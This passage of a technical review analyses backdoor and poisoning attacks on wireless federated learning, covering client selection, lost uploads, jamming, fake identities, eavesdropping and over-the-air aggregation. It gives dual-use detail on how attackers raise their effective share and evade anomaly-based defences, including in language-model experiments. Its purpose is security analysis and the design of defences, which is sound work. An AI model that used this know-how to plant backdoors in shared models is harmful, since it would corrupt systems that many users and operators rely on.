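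To explain these results, they define a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. It is the squared distance the averaged update moves in the direction that distinguishes affected clients from clean ones, divided by the squared distance it moves in all other directions. During training, the ratio rises, peaks and then declines, because examples the model has already learned produce little further change. The peak comes earlier when more clients are affected.

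Zhao and colleagues predict that the ratio grows in proportion to $\rho$ up to one half, and their measured peaks are roughly consistent with this. But the ratio is defined with squared distances, so if each affected client contributed the same amount however many others there were, doubling $\rho$ would double the movement in the backdoor direction and quadruple its square. A proportional rise could therefore mean that each client contributes less as more are affected, perhaps because the shared model learns the trigger sooner. Above one half, the measured peak falls. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to having too few clean clients left for a reliable comparison, not to a weaker backdoor.

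How the poisoned data is spread across clients also affects defences that reject unusual updates. Two of the three that Zhao and colleagues tested kept the ASR close to zero when fewer than half of the clients were affected, but all three failed once most clients were affected. An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples could therefore defeat these defences by spreading the examples thinly across most clients, but would fail if the examples were concentrated on a minority.

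### The survey's comparison of four attacks

In their survey of wireless federated learning, Wan and colleagues compared four types of attack experimentally. They trained on Fashion-MNIST for 100 rounds, and the server selected 10 of 100 clients per round.

| Attack | CCR | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.1 | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| Split trigger | 0.2 | 57.1% | 75.6% |
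| Local model replacement | 0.5 | 72.0% | 88.9% |
| Global model replacement | 0.5 | 79.9% | 91.7% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that model poisoning (the last two rows) is stronger than data poisoning (the first two). They may well be right, but the experiment can't show it, because the CCR rises along with the ASR. The average round has one compromised client in the label-flipping attack and five in each model-replacement attack. Under the recurrence from the previous section, a single type of attack with a forgetting rate of 0.2 would settle at strengths of 0.36, 0.56 and 0.83 for the three CCRs in the table. Backdoor strength isn't the same as ASR, but the calculation shows that the CCR alone could produce a similar pattern.

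Wan and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that the low ASR of the split-trigger attack could be due to an insufficient CCR. Label flipping had half that CCR, so the same reasoning applies even more strongly to it, but they attribute its performance to the choice of target label.

Only the two model-replacement attacks have the same CCR, and they differ by 7.9 points. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the settings table lists no PDR for any of the attacks and the attackers may have poisoned different amounts of data. Wan and colleagues also assume that the server can select malicious clients continuously over several rounds, but they don't say how often it did. If it selected them more often than random choice would, the CCR understates their share of the updates.

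Main-task accuracy is lowest with ten compromised clients and highest with fifty, although more compromised clients should, if anything, do more damage. This is another sign that something besides the CCR changed. The ASRs for model replacement are also surprisingly low, at 72% to 80% even when the attacker controls half of all clients. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single amplified update raised the backdoor's success to almost 100%. The attacks in this comparison probably used much weaker amplification or differed from the original in some other way.

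Wan and colleagues then continued training with only honest clients and clean data to see how long each backdoor lasted. They describe the resulting table as recording changes in main-task accuracy, but its columns are labelled as backdoor accuracy and its round 0 values match the ASRs above exactly, so it must show the ASR.

| Attack | ASR after 0 honest rounds | After 10 | After 50 | Share of initial ASR left after 10 | After 50 |
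|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 46.6% | 15.0% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Split trigger | 57.1% | 22.8% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Local model replacement | 72.0% | 43.2% | 13.0% | 60% | 18% |
| Global model replacement | 79.9% | 64.9% | 49.5% | 81% | 62% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The model-replacement backdoors lost a smaller fraction of their initial ASR, so their higher starting point does not fully explain why they lasted longer. The loss also slowed over time. If global model replacement had kept losing 19% of its remaining ASR every ten rounds, its ASR would have been about 28% after 50 rounds instead of 49.5%.

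This still doesn't show that the type of attack caused the difference. A backdoor planted by half of the clients may make the model favor the target label by a wide margin, so it can weaken considerably before the ASR falls much. Global model replacement also takes place later, when the shared model has nearly converged and honest clients change it less. With a threshold of 50%, label flipping has a lifespan of zero, the split trigger and local model replacement last fewer than 10 rounds, and global model replacement lasts between 10 and 50.

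### A grid that would separate the effects

To separate the effect of the attack type from the effects of the two rates, an experimenter would have to run every attack at every combination of rates. Three values of each rate are enough if each is five times the one before, such as 2%, 10% and 50%. With 100 clients holding 500 images each, these rates mean 2, 10 or 50 compromised clients and 10, 50 or 250 poisoned images per compromised client. The table cells show the poisoned share of all data.

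| | PDR 2% | PDR 10% | PDR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CCR 2%** | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1% |
| **CCR 10%** | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| **CCR 50%** | 1% | 5% | 25% |

If the product rule holds, the three cells with 1% should have the same ASR, as should the two with 0.2% and the two with 5%. If saturation matters, ASR should be higher in the cells with more clients and fewer poisoned images per client. Comparing attacks within one cell shows the effect of attack type at equal rates. A trigger split into four pieces needs at least four clients, so it can't be tested in the top row.

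Testing three attacks in nine cells each and the split trigger in six makes 33 settings, or 165 runs with five random seeds per setting. The experimenter should use the same sequences of selected clients for all the attacks, start every attack at the same stage of training, and keep the learning rates, batch size, number of local passes and, for model replacement, the multiplier constant. For each run, the experimenter should record how many malicious updates entered the average, and measure the ASR and main-task accuracy at the end of the attack and after 10, 50 and 300 honest rounds. Runs with no compromised clients would give the baseline ASR of each trigger.

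A smaller set of runs could then identify why the rule fails. The experimenter would start with a single local step, IID data, no size limit and all clients taking part in every round. Under these conditions, cells with equal products should give the same result. Adding several local steps, non-IID data, a size limit and random client selection one at a time would show how much each change makes their results differ.

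## How scheduling, lost uploads and eavesdropping change the attack

Most of the calculations so far assume that the server selects every client equally often and receives every update it asks for. Radio networks rarely work that way, because some cars have a better connection than others and an update that arrives too late doesn't affect the shared model. The compromised clients' effective share, or weight in the average, can therefore be well above or below the compromised client rate (CCR).

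In a digital system, the server decodes each upload separately, so an update enters the average in full or not at all. If the updates are weighted equally, the effective share depends on which clients the server selects and which of their uploads arrive.

### Selecting clients by channel quality

A server can finish each round sooner by choosing clients with strong channels, because they upload faster. *Hidden in Rounds* (2026), a study of how Wi-Fi congestion slows federated learning, describes a large literature reporting shorter training times and modest accuracy gains from this kind of selection. However, clients with persistently poor connections then contribute too little to the shared model, a problem called participation bias.

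Suppose the server is $k$ times as likely to select any given compromised client as any given honest one. The expected share of compromised clients in a round is then approximately

$$\frac{k\times\text{CCR}}{k\times\text{CCR} + (1-\text{CCR})}$$

With a CCR of 0.1 and $k = 3$, the expected share is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. The table lists the share for other values.

| Selection chance relative to an honest client | CCR 1% | CCR 5% | CCR 10% | CCR 20% |
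|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Equal | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 times | 2.9% | 13.6% | 25% | 42.9% |
| 10 times | 9.2% | 34.5% | 52.6% | 71.4% |

Raising the average share from 10% to 25% increases the long-run backdoor strength from 0.36 to about 0.63 in the earlier recurrence, with a forgetting rate of 0.2.

A slightly better channel can triple a client's chance of being selected. *Biased Federated Learning under Wireless Heterogeneity* (2025) compares several selection rules, including Best Channel, which picks the clients with the highest channel gain at that moment. Suppose ten of 100 cars are compromised, the server picks the ten cars with the best channels, and all the channels undergo Rayleigh fading, a standard model for places with many reflections. Each car's received power then varies from round to round around its own average, following an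 exponential distribution. The server would select each compromised car three times as often as each honest one if the compromised cars' average power were only 1.8 times as high. In open country, where power falls with the square of distance, that is roughly the difference between being 1 km and 750 m from the base station. The effect is so large because the ten best channels come from the upper tail of the distribution, where a small difference in averages greatly changes a car's chance of selection.

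The same paper's Proportional Fairness rule divides each client's current gain by that client's own average. The server then picks each client when its channel is strong relative to that average, and the paper reports no bias on average. A third rule, Best Channel-Norm, makes a shortlist by channel gain and also considers the size of each client's local gradient. This could favour a compromised client, because its falsely labelled examples start with large errors and therefore large gradients. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns more generally that malicious clients may change their behaviour or their data to make the server more likely to select them.

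Still, compromised clients don't necessarily have the better channels. An attacker who spreads malware through an app infects cars with both good and bad connections. If many cars are infected, their average share of the uploads that arrive stays near the CCR, but if only one or two are, their location can matter more than their number. The settings in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (2025) illustrate the possible range. Ten of its 20 simulated clients can communicate with a probability of 0.4 to 0.5 in each round, and the other ten with a probability of 0 to 0.1. If two of the 20 were compromised, the CCR would be 10%, but they would supply about 18% of the uploads that arrive if both were in the first group and about 2% if both were in the second. These probabilities are assumptions chosen to test a correction for uneven participation. *Hidden in Rounds* comes closer to a real network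 by taking its clients' delivery rates from the network simulator ns-3, but it includes no attackers.

Participation bias may also make some honest clients more vulnerable to a weak backdoor. If the car on mountain roads rarely manages to upload its updates, the shared model will classify falling-rocks signs with a smaller margin.

A car's connection can also stay good or bad for many rounds. *Hidden in Rounds* does not model this, because it draws each client's participation independently in every round. Suppose a compromised car is parked near the base station and takes part in ten consecutive rounds, then in none of the next 90. With a forgetting rate of 0.05, the recurrence gives a backdoor strength of about 0.55 at the end of the ten rounds, compared with a peak of 0.22 for a car that takes part in every tenth round. The 90 honest rounds then reduce the stronger backdoor to almost nothing,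 so it would matter most if the operator released the model soon after the car's last upload.

### Lost and late uploads

*Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks* (2025) gives each client its own probability of failing to deliver an update, and the server averages only the updates it receives. Suppose one of ten selected cars is compromised. If five honest uploads fail, the compromised car's share of the average doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

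Lost uploads raise the compromised update's average weight only if they affect honest clients more than the compromised one. If every upload has a 50% chance of failing, the compromised update has an average weight of about 0.2 when it arrives, but it arrives only half the time, so its average weight over all rounds is still about 0.1. If the compromised upload arrives 90% of the time and each honest one 50%, the average over all rounds is about 0.18.

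*Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Mobile Wireless Networks* (2026) notes that standard digital federated averaging minimises a biased objective when some devices have permanently better uplinks than others. The effect builds up over training, which favours a model that suits the well-connected devices' data and, if that data is poisoned, the backdoor too.

A server could instead divide the sum by the number of updates it requested. With five honest uploads missing, the compromised update would keep its weight of 0.1, while the combined weight of the honest ones would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. This one-to-four ratio is the same as when the server divides by the number of updates it received, but the shared model moves only half as far in that round.

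Many uploads arrive too late to be included in the average. How one slow car affects the others depends on how the cars share the radio band. With time-division access, they take turns using the whole band. With frequency-division access, each car has its own slice of the band and all transmit at once. Suppose ten cars share the band and the server closes the round after 80 seconds. Eight of the cars each need 7 seconds on the whole band, or 70 seconds on a tenth of it. The other two are in a deep fade and need three times as long.

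With frequency division, the two slow cars would each need 210 seconds and miss the deadline, but the other eight would finish in time, so a compromised car with an ordinary channel would send 1/8 of the uploads received. With time division, the slow cars would take 42 seconds together if they went first, leaving time for only five of the others. The compromised car would then send 1/7 of the uploads received if it was among those five, and none otherwise.

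Deadlines can also exclude attackers who do more work than honest clients, such as those in the semantic-trigger experiments of Herath and colleagues. A server with a tight deadline might drop many of their updates for arriving late, without detecting the attack. Attackers who change only the labels of existing images avoid this delay.

### Jamming and dropped packets

An attacker can also cause the losses by jamming the wireless signals. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) simulates ten radio sensors that jointly train a classifier to distinguish two ways of encoding data in a radio signal. Each sensor has 1,000 examples and takes part in all 100 rounds, and the transmissions are separated in time or frequency. Without jamming, the shared model reached 94.4% accuracy. The attacker blocked one sensor's uploads to the server, or its downloads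 of the shared model, in every round. The table shows the results for four of the ten sensors.

| Target sensor | Accuracy of its local model without jamming | Accuracy of shared model, uploads jammed | Accuracy of shared model, downloads jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.1% | 93.6% | 63.1% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 84.8% | 96.2% |

Blocking uploads did the most damage when the sensor's local model was poor. Shi and Sagduyu explain that such a sensor probably has unusual data that no other sensor can replace. Blocking downloads could do much more damage, and the resulting 63.1% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. A sensor that can't receive the shared model keeps training its own old one and still uploads the result, so the server averages models that no longer share the starting point that federated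 averaging relies on. One result in the table is above the 94.4% baseline, so differences of a couple of points may be due to chance.

The attacker in this study tries to lower accuracy and does not plant a backdoor. Jamming downloads would be of little use to a backdoor attacker, because the visible loss of accuracy would alert the operator. Jamming honest uploads could help by raising the effective share of compromised clients. But with ten clients per round, one of them compromised, the attacker would have to block five of the nine honest uploads to double that share.

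They could need fewer if they chose the right ones. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) combined dropped uploads with poisoning. In one experiment, 100 clients trained a classifier of handwritten digits, the server selected ten per round, and only 15 clients had images of the digit 0. The attacker wanted the model to misclassify that digit. The server limited the size of each update, which weakens amplified updates. After 100 rounds, the results were as follows.

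| Attack | Accuracy on the digit 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Drop the uploads of 7 of the 15 clients | 0.59 |
| Poison 7 clients | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Combining poisoning with dropped uploads lowered accuracy by 40 points, slightly more than the 35-point sum of their separate losses. Choosing which clients to target was essential. In a separate test without poisoning, dropping the uploads of 15 random clients left accuracy at 0.82. Without the size limit, poisoning was more effective than dropping, because amplified updates could overcome the honest ones even if none were dropped.

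This was a targeted attack without a trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors. The result probably carries over best to semantic triggers such as sunglasses, because blocking the few honest clients that have correctly labelled images of sunglasses would make the model forget the backdoor more slowly. An attacker using a yellow square has no such clients to block, because honest clients' data doesn't contain that trigger.

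One experiment, in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023), measures a backdoor when links fail, but in a system without a server. Each of the 60 clients exchanged updates with 12 others on average and did its own averaging. Three well-connected clients (5%) were malicious, used a poisoned data rate (PDR) of 0.5 and multiplied their updates by ten. The researchers made zero, two, four or six of each client's links fail at random.

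The paper compares the attacks when the models reached a given accuracy on clean images. At accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9, missing updates generally helped the attacker. At 0.95 and 0.97, when the backdoor was already working well, missing updates made no further difference. Averaging fewer updates gives more weight to any malicious update that arrives, which may explain the early advantage. But if missing updates also slowed the learning, the attackers had more rounds before the models reached 0.8, and that alone could have strengthened the backdoor. According to the paper's introduction, attackers can amplify a backdoor by causing network failures, but the failures in this experiment were random.

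### Fake identities

In the earlier example, adding five fake clients for each of the four compromised cars raised the CCR from 4% to 20%. *CARVY-FL* (2026) also includes fake clients in its threat model.

Sharing a radio transmitter can limit this multiplication, because each account has to send its own update. In the time-division example, a car with six selected accounts would need 42 seconds of the 80-second round. With frequency division, the car would have to split its transmission power among six slices, which slows each upload. Neither limit applies if the server accepts uploads over the internet, since the attacker can then run the fake clients on a machine with a wired connection.

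Selection by channel quality also makes a car's fake accounts appear together, because they share an antenna and so have a good or bad channel at the same time. With 24 malicious accounts among 120 and ten selected per round, uniform selection picks an average of two malicious accounts per round, usually from different cars. Under Best Channel, a round would typically include all six accounts of one car or none. If the compromised cars' channels are no better than the others, the malicious share still averages about 20%, but in a single round it is often 0% or 60%. This could help an attacker with a split trigger, but it could also expose the accounts, because a base station might notice that the signals of six supposedly separate cars always fade together.

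If the server weights clients by how much data they report, an attacker can overstate its data instead of creating fake accounts. In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker claims a dataset that doesn't exist. If nine honest cars have 500 images each and a compromised car claims 4,500, its effective share is one half.

### Compressed updates

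Clients can save upload time by compressing their updates. SignSGD, for example, sends only whether each parameter should increase or decrease. This takes one bit per parameter instead of 32, so the digit-reading network's update shrinks from 6.7 megabytes to about 0.2 megabytes.

This kind of compression also removes the advantage of amplifying an update. Multiplying an update by ten doesn't change any of its signs, so a compromised client has no more influence on a parameter than an honest one. If the server takes a majority vote on each parameter, a single client can change the outcome only where the others are almost evenly divided.

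*FinBack* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several compression methods against backdoors and found that most gave no effective protection. SignSGD did, without significantly reducing the shared model's accuracy. The paper then presented an attack on SignSGD that concentrates on changes honest clients are unlikely to oppose. This attack raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 10% to over 90% with only 1% of clients compromised.

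The protection therefore depended on attackers not adapting to it. Only one of FinBack's two versions assumes that the server colludes with the attacker, which is a much stronger assumption than control of 1% of the clients. Both versions also adjust the trigger, so some of the 90% could come from a trigger that works without any poisoning, as IBA's does.

### What an eavesdropper learns

Anyone in range can receive a radio signal. Wan and colleagues argue in their survey that this makes wireless federated learning more exposed than wired systems, because compromised clients can overhear honest clients' updates and use them to build malicious ones that escape detection.

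A compromised client already receives the current shared model from the server. If it could also overhear honest updates, it could learn how much the honest clients differ from one another, and so how unusual a malicious update can be before it stands out. It could also learn how many clients are taking part, which helps with model replacement.

Li and colleagues' attack relies on this information. A neural network called a graph autoencoder learns how the overheard updates relate to one another and generates a malicious update with a similar structure, without using any training data. *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and lets the attacker choose which overheard updates to learn from. In both studies, the attack gradually reduced accuracy, and the defences tested failed to detect it.

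However, the attacker in both studies tries to maximize the shared model's training loss and uses no trigger or target label, so the results aren't evidence that eavesdropping helps to plant a backdoor. A backdoor needs a specific change to the model, and an update can resemble the honest ones without making that change.

Both attacks also require the attacker to read the updates, which encryption normally prevents. Li and colleagues reply in the 2023 paper that researchers have sometimes deciphered encrypted information. Severi and colleagues treat encryption as typical and include unencrypted traffic only to find the maximum possible damage. Encryption is the more realistic assumption for a deployed system, since ordinary web connections already use it.

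Their experiments also show how much reading updates helps an attacker find the honest clients whose uploads it would most like to drop. When updates are encrypted, the attacker sees only which clients take part in each round and how the shared model changes afterwards.

| Measurement | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Digit images: relevant clients found after 30 rounds, out of 15 | 14.25 | 4.75 |
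| Digit images: accuracy on the target class after dropping 15 clients (0.80 without attack) | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Encyclopedia articles: relevant clients found after 30 rounds, out of 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Encyclopedia articles: accuracy on the target class after dropping 5 clients (0.53 without attack) | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Encryption protected the digit classifier well but the text classifier hardly at all. Severi and colleagues suggest that models for complex tasks forget a class in rounds when none of the relevant clients take part, so an observer can identify those clients without decrypting anything.

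Timing also makes it harder to copy honest updates. To use this round's updates, the attacker has to receive them, train the autoencoder and upload the result before the deadline. Under time division, a compromised client near the end of the queue could receive most of the other clients' updates before sending its own. Under frequency division, all clients finish uploading at about the same time, so the attacker might have to rely on updates from earlier rounds.

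### Triggers sent by radio

Sometimes the training data consists of radio signals, as with Shi and Sagduyu's sensors. An outsider with a transmitter can then add a pattern to the signals honest clients record. The compromised client rate is zero, but every client in range may have altered data.

*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger of this kind, though not in federated learning. In semantic communication, a neural network converts an image into a compact signal that represents its content, and the receiver uses other networks to reconstruct and classify the image. In the paper's setup, two transmitters send CIFAR-10 images to one receiver at the same time. The attacker transmits a weak, fixed waveform during some training steps and again during testing.

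The receiver learned to assign the second transmitter's images to the target class whenever the trigger waveform was present, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high over a broad range of trigger strengths and poisoning rates. The ASR for the first transmitter's images stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. Average classification accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

To plant this backdoor, someone has to change the labels or the training program at the receiver, which a distant transmitter can't do with a radio signal alone. In the poisoned training steps, the training objective replaces the true label of the second transmitter's image with the attacker's target. The first transmitter's images escaped the attack partly because their labels stayed correct.

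If honest sensors recorded a stray waveform and labelled their data correctly, they would work against the attacker by training the model to ignore the waveform. The defence in the same study adds similar waveforms during training but keeps the true labels, and it reduces the ASR to near chance.

In principle, an outsider could avoid this problem by transmitting the trigger only when the real signal already belongs to the target class. The true label would then be the one the attacker wants, as in Hao and colleagues' attack, which leaves labels unchanged. But the attacker would have to know what the legitimate transmitters are sending and when, and Sagduyu and colleagues didn't test this approach. If it worked, it could spread a small amount of poisoned data over many clients, which was effective in Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiments.

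The ASR fell to near chance when the waveform's timing relative to the legitimate signal differed between training and testing. Varying the timing during training largely prevented this drop. With five possible offsets, the attack kept 94.6% of the ASR it had with matched timing, and with ten it kept 91.5%.

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) also describes an attack that requires access to the labels. The attacker creates triggers by pushing a transmitter's power amplifier into distortion, so the pattern is in the signal before anyone records it. Salmi and Bogucka argue that this is more practical than tampering with a stored dataset, which security systems may prevent. But the attacker must still change the labels of the distorted signals to the target.

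### Does channel noise weaken a backdoor?

Noise on a digital radio link is unlikely to weaken the backdoor by distorting a malicious update. Error-correcting codes let the receiver repair a limited number of wrong bits, and a further check normally detects messages that it couldn't repair, so the server receives either the exact update or nothing. More noise causes more lost or delayed uploads, which changes the effective share only if some clients lose more than others.

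Some experiments test backdoors under noise, but in different settings. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) studies a setting where the clients hold different features of the same examples, such as a bank and a shop with records on the same customers, and may not have the labels. When the server added random noise to the gradients as a defence, the ASR of an earlier attack, VILLAIN, dropped significantly, while the paper's own attack was much more resistant. The paper attributes this resistance to its attack not relying on the server for label information, which suggests that the noise weakened the other attacks by corrupting information they needed. Compromised cars label their own images, so they would not have this weakness.

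The two studies of radio triggers tested how easily a model can recognise a trigger in a noisy input signal. Neither measured what happens to a backdoor when the clients' uploads travel over a noisy link. Salmi and Bogucka's attack had an ASR of about 95% with 5% of the training signals poisoned, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, where the signal is about six times as powerful as the noise. Two earlier attacks needed poisoning rates of 12% and 15% for the same result. Sagduyu and colleagues found that the ASR fell as the trigger became weaker relative to the legitimate signal.

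## Over-the-air aggregation: when the server sees only the sum

In over-the-air aggregation, each client sends its parameter changes as the amplitudes of analogue signals, so fading and noise change the numbers that reach the server, unlike in a digital system. The strength of a client's transmission also affects how much its update counts.

All the clients transmit in the same radio band at the same time, so adding clients doesn't lengthen the upload, and the server can include every client in every round. The share of compromised clients in each round then equals the compromised client rate (CCR), except when clients with weak channels don't transmit. An attacker who controls 5 of 100 cars no longer has to wait for one of them to be selected, and there are no rounds with only honest clients, during which the backdoor would fade.

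### Transmit power as weight

Let $a_i$ be client $i$'s channel gain, the factor by which the channel multiplies the amplitude of its signal. Let $u_i$ be the factor by which the client scales its update before sending it, and $w^t$ the noise at the receiver. If the clients align their signals so that the waves add up instead of cancelling, the server receives

$$y^t = \sum_{i \in S_t} a_i\,u_i\,\Delta_i^t + w^t$$

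The product $a_i u_i$ determines how much each update counts. If all the cars used the same $u_i$, those with strong channels would count for more. Channel inversion prevents this by having each client compensate for its own channel:

$$u_i = \frac{A}{a_i}$$

Here $A$ is an amplitude that all clients agree on. A car with a gain of 0.2 scales its signal five times as much as a car with a gain of 1, so both signals arrive equally strong. The server divides the sum by $mA$, where $m$ is the number of clients, and gets the equally weighted average plus a noise term, $w^t/(mA)$.

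This works only if every client follows the rule. Suppose one of ten cars transmits at three times the agreed amplitude. The server still divides by $10A$, so that car's update enters the shared model with a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The other nine keep their weights of 0.1, so the weights add up to 1.2 and the compromised car holds a quarter of the total. The server receives the same signal whether a car transmits at a higher amplitude or enlarges its update, so this is the amplification used in model replacement.

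Power grows with the square of amplitude, so tripling the amplitude takes nine times the power. A limit on transmit power therefore caps the attack, but the cap depends on the channels. Suppose all clients have the same power limit and honest updates have a length of at most $L$. The client with the weakest channel, with gain $a_{\min}$, must be able to reach the amplitude $A$ at full power, and this fixes $A$ for everyone. A compromised client with gain $a_A$ can then move the shared model in one round by at most

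$$\frac{L}{m}\times\frac{a_A}{a_{\min}}$$

An honest client can move the aggregate by at most $L/m$. The power limit works like a size limit on updates, but a looser one for clients with strong channels. If the weakest car has a gain of 0.2 and the compromised car has a gain of 1, the weakest car's bad connection lets the compromised car count up to five times as much as it should.

Systems can reduce this advantage by excluding clients with very weak channels from the round. *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation* (Sifaou and Li, 2021) uses a minimum gain of 0.1 in its simulations. Under Rayleigh fading with an average power gain of 1, this excludes only about 1% of clients per round, but the signal from a compromised client with a gain of 1 can still arrive at ten times the agreed amplitude. With ten clients, that is enough for model replacement if the distance from the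 shared model to the backdoored model is no greater than the size of the largest honest update. A minimum gain of 0.5 would reduce the factor to two but exclude about 22% of clients per round.

These limits assume that the attacker uses an ordinary transmitter. *BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows analytically that a single attacker with a very powerful transmitter or a very strong channel can stop the model from converging.

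### Why the server can't check individual updates

The server can't tell which client transmitted too strongly, because it never receives the individual updates. For example, the sum for a parameter is +1 whether ten clients each send +0.1 or one sends +10 and the other nine each send −1. The server can't discard an outlier or compare two clients' updates, so defences that use individual updates don't work without changes. The server could scale down the sum when its norm is too large, but this would shrink the honest updates too.

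Zhu and colleagues call over-the-air aggregation a form of secure aggregation, a term usually used for cryptographic protocols that show the server only the sum of the clients' updates. They calculate that the information the sum reveals about any one client's update is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients. Their privacy analysis leaves out malicious clients, but the same effect would help hide a malicious update.

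### Full power for honest clients

Fan and colleagues propose "best effort voting" (BEV), in which honest clients always transmit at full power instead of equalising their signals. Attackers then lose the advantage of being the only clients at full power.

Their convergence analysis shows how large that advantage is under channel inversion. They assume that all clients have the same power limit and the same kind of Rayleigh fading. With $K$ attackers among $m$ clients, training with a small learning rate converges if

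$$\frac{m-K}{\sqrt m} > \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,K$$

Rearranging this shows that each full-power attacker counts, on average, as much as $\sqrt{\pi m}/2$ honest clients. The number grows with $m$ because the weakest channel is usually weaker when there are more channels, so honest clients have to transmit at lower power. The table applies this to a single attacker.

| Clients in the round | Honest clients that one full-power attacker outweighs | Attacker's effective share, channel inversion | Average effective share, everyone at full power |
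|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 24% | 10% |
| 100 | 8.9 | 8.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Fan and colleagues state the resulting limit on attackers among $m$ clients as $m/(1+\sqrt{\pi m})$, but their condition gives $m/(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\pi m})$. For ten clients, the corrected limit is 2.6 attackers instead of 1.5. If every client transmits at full power, the limit is half of the clients.

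The experiments tested both schemes on MNIST with ten clients and IID data. Under channel inversion, training still worked with three attackers but failed with four. Under the full-power scheme, it still worked with four, but more slowly. A single attacker with the strongest channel was enough to defeat channel inversion but not the full-power scheme. Without an attack, the full-power scheme reduced accuracy by about 2% because it gave more weight to clients with strong channels.

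The attackers in these tests sent the reverse of their true gradients to stop the model from learning. They had to outweigh the honest clients, which is why the limit is one half. A backdoor attacker doesn't have to outweigh them, and one compromised client in 100 was enough in the DOPA experiments. At best, the full-power scheme brings the attacker's average effective share back down to the CCR. For one attacker among ten clients and a forgetting rate of 0.2, the earlier recurrence predicts that reducing this share from 24% to 10% would lower the long-run backdoor strength from 0.61 to 0.36 but not remove the backdoor.

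### Grouping the clients

Sifaou and Li let the server recover some information about individual clients by dividing them into random groups in every round and giving each group its own time slot. The signals add up within a group, so the server receives one average per group. It then takes the geometric median of these averages, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. One extreme group can't move the median as far as it could move an ordinary average.

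In their simulations, 100 clients formed 20 groups of five. The upload took 20 time slots, compared with one if all clients had transmitted together and 100 if each had transmitted separately. Grouping also lowers the number of attackers the defense can tolerate. A geometric median of individual updates tolerates attackers as long as they make up fewer than half of the clients. With groups, each attacker can contaminate a different group, so the guarantee holds only if there are fewer attackers than half the number of groups, which here means at most nine attackers, or a CCR of 9%. Some attackers will usually land in the same group by chance, so it takes about 13 to contaminate half of the groups on average.

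Sifaou and Li used MNIST to test two attacks meant to lower ordinary accuracy. In the first, nine malicious clients sent random numbers, which defeated simple averaging but not the grouped scheme. In the second, malicious clients replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, and accuracy fell somewhat as the number of malicious clients grew. Neither attack used a trigger. A backdoored update of normal size might shift its group's average so little that the geometric median hardly reduces its influence.

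Random grouping also wastes honest updates. Suppose 6 of 40 clients are malicious and the server forms five groups of eight. On average, only 1.2 of the groups contain no malicious client, so rejecting every contaminated group would discard most of the honest clients' updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedSAC, a method that tries to group the malicious clients together instead.

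1. The server computes a reference update from a small, clean dataset of its own.
2. It rejects any group whose average points in too different a direction from the reference.
3. Each client gains reputation when the server accepts its group and loses reputation when the server rejects it.
4. The server gives the clients with the lowest reputations a weight of zero and places them in the same groups. It treats as many clients as malicious as there are attackers, so it has to know or estimate that number.
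5. It sorts the remaining clients by channel strength relative to their assigned weight. Clients with similar values share a group, which reduces the effect of noise.

Yao and colleagues tested this with 40 clients, 6 of them malicious, each holding images of only one class. On CIFAR-10, FedSAC improved accuracy over random grouping by 5.9% to 7.1%, depending on the attack. FedSAC worked best with two groups, while random grouping needed five. However, sorting by channel strength without adjusting the weights sometimes reduced accuracy. Honest clients with channels similar to the attackers' often ended up in the attackers' groups and contributed less, so a car on a mountain road could lose its influence because of its location.

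The three attacks in these tests reversed the gradients, sent random numbers or flipped all the labels, so FedSAC's evaluation doesn't cover backdoors either. Its reasoning also fits backdoors poorly. Yao and colleagues argue that the server will reject an attacker's groups more often than honest ones in the long run, because an attacker that behaves too benignly should no longer count as an attacker. This is reasonable if the only harm is lower accuracy, but because the server's clean data contains no triggers, a backdoored update can closely match the reference and still do harm.

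### Trust-Then-Inspect

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) test backdoors under over-the-air aggregation in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*. Their defence, Trust-Then-Inspect, gives up over-the-air transmission for clients whose trustworthiness is uncertain. The experiments use 20 clients with non-IID data over 100 rounds. Six clients (30%) are malicious and attack in every round.

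Each client first calculates a few statistics about its update and reports them to the server. For images, these are the update's direction relative to the shared model, its length, and how much of it is concentrated in the 1% of parameters that change most. The server combines each client's statistics into a trust score and ranks the clients by it. The top ten transmit over the air, the next six upload their updates separately, and the server excludes the bottom four.

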